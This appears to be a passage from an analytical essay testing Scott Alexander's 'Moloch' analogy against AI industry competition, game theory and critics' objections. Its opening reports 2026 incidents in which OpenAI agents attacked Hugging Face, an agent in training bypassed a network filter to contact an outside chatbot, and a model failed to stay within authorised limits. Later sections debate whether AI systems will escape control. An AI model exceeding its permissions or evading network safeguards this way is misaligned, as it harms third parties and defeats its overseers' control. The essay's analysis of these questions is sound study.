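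Several voluntary pauses took place in 2026, although Dasdan had written at the end of 2025 that such pauses "fail to materialize". After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped most work in which its strongest models use tools, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after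 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

OpenAI lost time and a product launch through these decisions while its competitors carried on. However, it paused training only after its systems had misbehaved, and a company whose agents break into another company has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI was in a similar position to a fish farm owner who installs a filter because the waste has begun to kill his own fish. The shelved model is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before any release. But shelving it may also have been in OpenAI's interest, since businesses may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. To show that a developer can resist the race, we would need a case in which it gave up an advantage to prevent harm that would fall mainly on others.

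Some people in the industry asked for a general slowdown. In July, employees published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators who would work inside each company, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

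Altman's reply fits an assurance game, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, because a company in one would welcome a slowdown by its rivals and could say so without meaning to slow down itself. Accepting evaluators did not limit either company's pace, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, so an agreement on pace might have had a holdout from the start, like Mike on the lake.

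The evaluators could still matter by telling each company whether the others were keeping their promises. Armstrong's model suggests they should be careful what they reveal. A company may trust a rival more after learning that it takes precautions, but less after learning that it has almost caught up.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By Ostrom's standards, it has known members and some monitoring. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and it does not bind developers in other countries. On 4 October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead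 a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The United States had also announced a dialogue on superintelligence with China on 25 September, along with a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either may build. That same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, which suggests he thinks losing control of it would be far less harmful than a state would have to believe before pausing alone.

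## The charge that the analogy is trivial or cannot be tested

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, competition seemed to be making the company less cautious. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, one of the restraints Alexander describes seemed to be working, since a company that sells an unreliable agent may lose customers. The Moloch analogy can explain both decisions, but it could have explained the opposite decisions just as easily.

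Critics can therefore argue that the analogy is either trivial or untestable. On a weak reading, it means that a Nash equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other outcome, which every economist knows. The strong reading is that competition destroys whatever people value unless a brake prevents it. The brakes include surplus resources, physical limits, the need to please customers, and cooperation of any kind, so defenders can always credit a brake when something people value survives, and no outcome could contradict the strong reading.

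The story in Alexander's essay covers every possible outcome, because it attributes what people lose to Moloch and what they keep to a second god, Elua. In a passage that *Moloch Hasn't Won* quotes, he described Elua as a god of art, science and love whose enemies keep meeting with "unfortunate accidents". He added that no one knows exactly how Elua has survived.

### Trivial to some readers, false to others

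Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the core idea, that Nash equilibria may be inefficient, is more or less trivial, although thinking about it may eventually lead somewhere deep. Another commenter agreed and asked what else the idea of a trap contained. A reader on LessWrong was surprised that Alexander never used the word "externalities", the economists' term for effects on people who have no part in a decision. Someone replied that the coffee growers' secret pesticide is a problem of information, not an externality. The first reader then doubted that the essay was about a single concept.

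Mowshowitz summarised the strong reading with the refrain "Gotcha! You die anyway." On this reading, people who give in to competition lose everything they value, and walling themselves off only delays the loss until competition reaches them. He quoted a commenter, Raymond, who imagined a king with five districts and 20 competent managers. The king could govern well by assigning four managers to each district, but Raymond thought he would lose to a king who sent 10 or 15 of his managers to conquer more districts. Mowshowitz answered that kingdoms do not reliably expand to their breaking points.

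He treated Alexander's cases as predictions and thought most had failed. This differs from the charge that nobody can test the analogy, because an untestable claim cannot be refuted. Alexander could reply that his brakes explain the exceptions and will not last. That defence is fair only if someone can identify the brakes before the outcome is known.

Mowshowitz also made the idea harder to refute in one respect. He suggested that people usually give up what they value so that others will notice the sacrifice, and that the sacrifice almost never makes them more competitive. He admitted that he had not yet justified this suggestion. If Moloch covers both sacrifices that make people more competitive and those that don't, it covers almost every loss.

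The weak reading has more content than it seems to, because knowing that bad equilibria exist does not tell anyone how common they are. Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and all the payoffs are random. In an equilibrium, each player gets more than they would by switching alone, so only the outcome in which both switch could be better for both. A player prefers that outcome only if its payoff is higher than both of the other two, which happens a third of the time. The chance that both players prefer it is therefore 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. With ten players, the chance that some other outcome is better for everybody is below 2%.

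Real payoffs are not random, and sharing a lake makes bad equilibria much more likely. But anyone who sees traps everywhere is claiming that they are far more common than they would be if payoffs were random, and would have to count cases to support that.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The agency claim can become empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018 in "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his argument in three steps:

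1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system that maximises a utility function need not be goal-directed.

The first step can easily be proved by giving a score of 1 to the exact history that occurs and 0 to every other history. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace illustrated this with a creature that just twitches, which counts by this method as a perfect maximiser of twitching.

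The designer label and its imitator had no potential function, but a potential can depend only on the current colours of their coats. A score that depends on the whole history could be highest when the colours keep changing, and the market could then be described as maximising that score. Similarly, the board whose votes went in circles could be described as liking to pay to change its mind.

Calling an organisation an optimiser is empty unless we restrict what its utility function can depend on. Suppose a board compares ten projects in pairs and must give each project the same score whatever the alternative. There are 45 pairs, so the board could make its choices in 2⁴⁵ different ways, or about 35 trillion. Only 3.6 million of these fit a ranking of the ten projects, about one in ten million, so random choices would almost never pass this test. If the board's choices do pass, an observer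 who knows its ranking can predict all 45 of them from a list of ten items.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) judged Shah broadly correct but found the issue more complex than he had presented it. The commenter who set out his three steps called the argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between consistent choices and goals. Grace's title likewise suggests a pressure toward goals that falls short of proof.

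One reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, explained where such a pressure might come from. Suppose a machine will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, an apple for a cherry, and a cherry for a banana. A trader can take three cents from it and leave it with the fruit it started with. Developers who score a machine by its results will train this habit out of it.

This reply works well for AI systems but less well for markets. Nobody trains the coat market or scores its results. Both firms can stay in business for years while their customers pay for the redesigns.

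### Survival and fitness

The selection claim has a similar weakness. If "fit" means "likely to survive" and the only evidence of fitness is survival, then "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive. Philosophers of biology debated this problem for decades. In the 1970s, Karl Popper called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory, but he later withdrew the criticism.

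In 1979, the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty defended natural selection by treating fitness as a propensity, a tendency an organism has whether or not events bring it out. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was no fitter than the other. Similarly, a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and an engineer can find out how fragile it is by measuring its thickness.

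Suppose an accountant uses furniture makers' costs to estimate that 6% of those with dust fans will close each year, compared with 5% of those without. Of 100 firms of each kind, about 54 with fans and 60 without should still be open after ten years. But about one time in five, the group with fans would have at least as many survivors by chance. With 10,000 firms of each kind, that would practically never happen. The claim can therefore be tested, but a few striking survivors or bankruptcies can't settle it.

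The growth formula for the careful firms also becomes circular if an observer calculates their disadvantage from their falling market share. If the observer estimates it from the accounts instead, the formula's prediction can turn out to be wrong. With a 20% disadvantage, careful firms that start with half the market should have about 2% after 20 years. If they still have 40%, either the accounts were wrong or new founders keep buying fans, and the observer can check how many founders do.

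Foresight and learning are also a serious alternative to selection as an explanation of what companies do. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, José Luis Ricón objected to Alexander's comparison of markets with evolution. Evolution can only respond to what has already happened, but people who expect a shortage can prepare for it, and companies can learn from one another. So if dust fans become rarer, researchers should find out how much of the decline comes from careful firms closing and how much from owners unplugging their fans. If nearly all of it comes from owners unplugging their fans, selection did not cause the decline, though fear of competition may have.

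### What a bus service is for

The management consultant Stafford Beer, who worked in cybernetics, the field Wiener founded, coined the slogan "The purpose of a system is what it does". Alexander attacked it in April 2025 in "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". If the slogan were true, no system could fail at its purpose. Alexander pointed out that a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure all of them, and that New York's buses do not run to emit carbon dioxide.

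He also thought people used the slogan selectively. In a passage quoted in *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025), a blog post about his essay, he wrote that nobody cites it to prove that airlines exist to carry passengers, and that people use it for surprising accusations, such as that the police must want to tolerate crime because they solve so little of it.

Several readers defended better versions, which Alexander discussed in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One explained that Beer's clients often defended a failing system by repeating what it was for. Another quoted the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who advised working out a system's purpose by watching its behavior. This reader added that a system can seem to work toward a goal no one intended, because it adapts when people push against it.

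That version is testable. Alexander imagined a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, with a network of pipes along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. Someone who watched the department for a day might confuse it with a dirty bus service. But if a donor offered both organizations free electric vehicles, the bus service would probably accept and the department would refuse. Kenton and colleagues proposed this test for agents.

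Alexander accepted Meadows's way of talking for systems that have no designer and contain no humans. That leaves out markets, which nobody designed but which are made up of people.

Some readers preferred Pournelle's Iron Law, which they took to mean that an organisation set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander asked whether crime would fall if a country abolished its police. This is a good test of the strongest version of the law, but a weaker version would pass, because a police force could prevent much crime and still spend part of its budget on work that only makes it look busy.

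One reader thought the slogan was an attempt to express the same idea as "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander replied that a nuclear arms race is a good example of Moloch, but that it would be odd to call the race the purpose of a system of two countries, and he was not sure "system" was the right word. People who use the slogan usually infer that somebody wants the bad result, whereas Alexander's essay is about results that nobody wants. The payoffs in his fish farm example explain the dirty lake without appeal to a purpose.

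However, some of his criticisms apply to other parts of his essay. He accused people who use the slogan of picking out whichever effect they disliked most. In 2014 he had looked at the gigantic copies of Venice and Paris in the Las Vegas desert and suspected that no philosophy on Earth would endorse the place. Ricón replied that many visitors enjoy spending their money there, so even a utilitarian, who judges everything by its effect on welfare, would have trouble showing that the city does harm. Las Vegas is a coordination failure only if its visitors, workers and owners would all trade it for something else.

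Alexander's 2025 account of house prices also shows how much an explanation based on a single trap can leave out. He listed six causes, including residents who want to keep their suburbs quiet, environmentalists who protect empty land, opponents of gentrification, and investors who leave homes empty. Given that list, the bidding war between parents that he described in 2014 is one possible cause to weigh against the others.

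### A rival god

The AI researcher Richard Ngo tested the idea of Moloch against a parallel one in his dialogue "Meditations on Mot". A man called Carl blames Mot, the Canaanite god of death, for everything that people suffer because they lack technology, such as incurable diseases, and even for the absence of skyscrapers that are miles high. His friend Allen objects that nothing is holding technology back. It just doesn't exist until people do the hard work of inventing it. Carl agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

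According to Carl, people have to invent ways to cooperate just as they invent machines, and he considers the limited liability company as important as the steam engine. Inventors took most of a century to get from the first commercial steam engine to James Watt's design, and agreements also take years of negotiation, trust-building and shared standards. Agreements also need protection from misuse, since fascist and communist rulers won power by praising cooperation. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop treating it as a cause of anything.

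He then offers other explanations of Las Vegas. The city could show how well markets coordinate strangers, or how wisely the American constitution lets one city allow what most others forbid. It could even show restraint, because there are countless worse ways to take money from tourists. Neither Moloch nor its opposite explains Las Vegas if the city can illustrate both equally well.

The dialogue is a strong objection to answering "Moloch" when asked why people are poor or sick. It is weaker against the fish farm example, where the two gods lead to different predictions. If the lake's problem were a lack of technology, a better filter would help. But cutting the price of a filter from $300 to $150 would change nothing, because a filter would still save its owner only $1. The council's charge would clean the lake with existing filters. An incurable disease is the opposite case, because a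 binding agreement among everyone on Earth would not cure a patient tomorrow.

A useful test is therefore whether a bad outcome would end if everyone involved could sign a binding contract today, using only existing tools. Carl could answer that a binding contract is also a tool, and one the farm owners lack. One commenter complained that the dialogue switches between physical inventions, such as wheels and vaccines, and social ones, such as companies and constitutions. Even if contracts count as technology, it helps the council to know that the lake needs a contract rather than a cheaper filter.

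A coordination failure requires a better outcome to be available, and Ngo's argument does show that "available" is vague. If the owners would need 50 years to build a court they all trust, the clean lake is hardly available now. Carl also dislikes the term because it suggests a sharp line between enough coordination and too little. He compares using the term to calling every car that can't go faster than 80 miles per hour a technology failure.

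### Making predictions in advance

One defence of the analogy is that a metaphor can suggest what to study without being a theory. In *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong, who helped model the race between AI developers, called the idea very interesting. He wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford might study it under a duller name, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors".

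But a metaphor can also lead people to see the same thing everywhere. Ricón mentioned readers who had noticed perverse incentives everywhere since finishing Alexander's essay, and said he had noticed cooperation everywhere since reading *The Voluntary City*, a book about how people solve public problems without the state.

Suppose that 20 of 100 bad outcomes are traps. A reader who expects traps recognises 19 of them, but also sees traps in 48 of the other 80 cases, so only 28% of the traps this reader finds are real. If the reader writes down each participant's options and payoffs before deciding, and still recognises the 19 but has only four false alarms, 83% are real. The reader uses the same metaphor both times, so the improvement comes from the checking.

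The brakes can also support predictions if researchers measure them first. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues counted each emissions tester's nearby competitors separately from the number of cars it passed, so they could have found that competition made testers stricter. Researchers could test Alexander's coffee example in a similar way. He expected a hidden poison to spread because buyers couldn't detect it, whereas Ricón expected a laboratory, a government or the buyers themselves to discover it and sue. If both are right that the outcome depends on detection, dangerous residues should be more common in countries that rarely test imported food. If residues are equally rare everywhere, something other than the fear of discovery is protecting coffee drinkers.

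Ricón thought that sweatshop owners might not be in a trap, and may simply not care much about their workers. Another test would be to propose a safety rule that binds every competitor. An owner who cuts corners only to keep up with rivals should support the rule, while an indifferent owner would oppose it if it cost money.

The formal models can be tested because they rule out some outcomes. For example, the fish farm model would be wrong if three selfish companies each owned a third of the farms, faced the same costs, and still left the lake dirty. Testing the models is difficult, though, because real lakes and markets are harder to measure than invented ones.

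The inference claim is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since by their own account their opponents say its work will destroy the world. They did not discuss Moloch. They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares make no falsifiable predictions about present systems, because the two attribute a chatbot's bad behavior to alien drives and say that a chatbot that behaves well may be playing a role. They compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

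One commenter replied that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so arguments about them have to rely on logic. This reasonably defends the claim that such dangers are possible, but estimating how likely they are requires evidence about real systems or close substitutes.

Barnett and colleagues also used a corporation to argue for optimism. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't easily take over the world. They expected AI systems to pass through a similar middle range of power, in which people would notice problems and correct them. This is the inference claim with a hopeful conclusion, and it needs the same kind of test. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits their view because OpenAI noticed it and responded, but it also fits the view that more capable systems will escape control. An event like this can't settle the disagreement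 unless each side says in advance which incidents would count against its view.

### A test for each claim

Each of the four claims has both an empty version and a version that could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Trivial reading | Reading with content | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whatever survived was able to survive. | A practice with a measured growth disadvantage loses ground at a predictable rate. | A costly practice keeps its share for decades, although new founders copy the existing firms. | Productive firms survive more often, but large inefficiencies last. In 45 experiments, competition made conduct only slightly worse on average. |
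| Target | A measure differs from the thing it measures. | Past some point, more pressure on a target makes the organisation serve its purpose less well. | An independent measure of the purpose keeps improving as the pressure rises. | Mixed. Language models optimised against a proxy improved and then got worse. England's four-hour target led to gaming but probably saved lives. |
| Agency | Its behaviour maximises some utility function. | The system adapts to keep reaching a narrow goal, and its members resist a change of goal. | The outcome reverses after a small change in payoffs, and nobody objects. | Some organisations probably qualify. The fish farms do not, and there is no practical way to score a whole market. |
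| Inference | AI systems resemble organisations in some ways. | A specific cause of bad conduct in organisations has the same effect in AI systems. | The cause is present in AI systems without the effect, or the effect remains after researchers remove the cause. | Teams of one Claude model behaved less ethically than single agents, but a later model nearly closed the gap in two of three settings. There is no direct evidence about superintelligence. |
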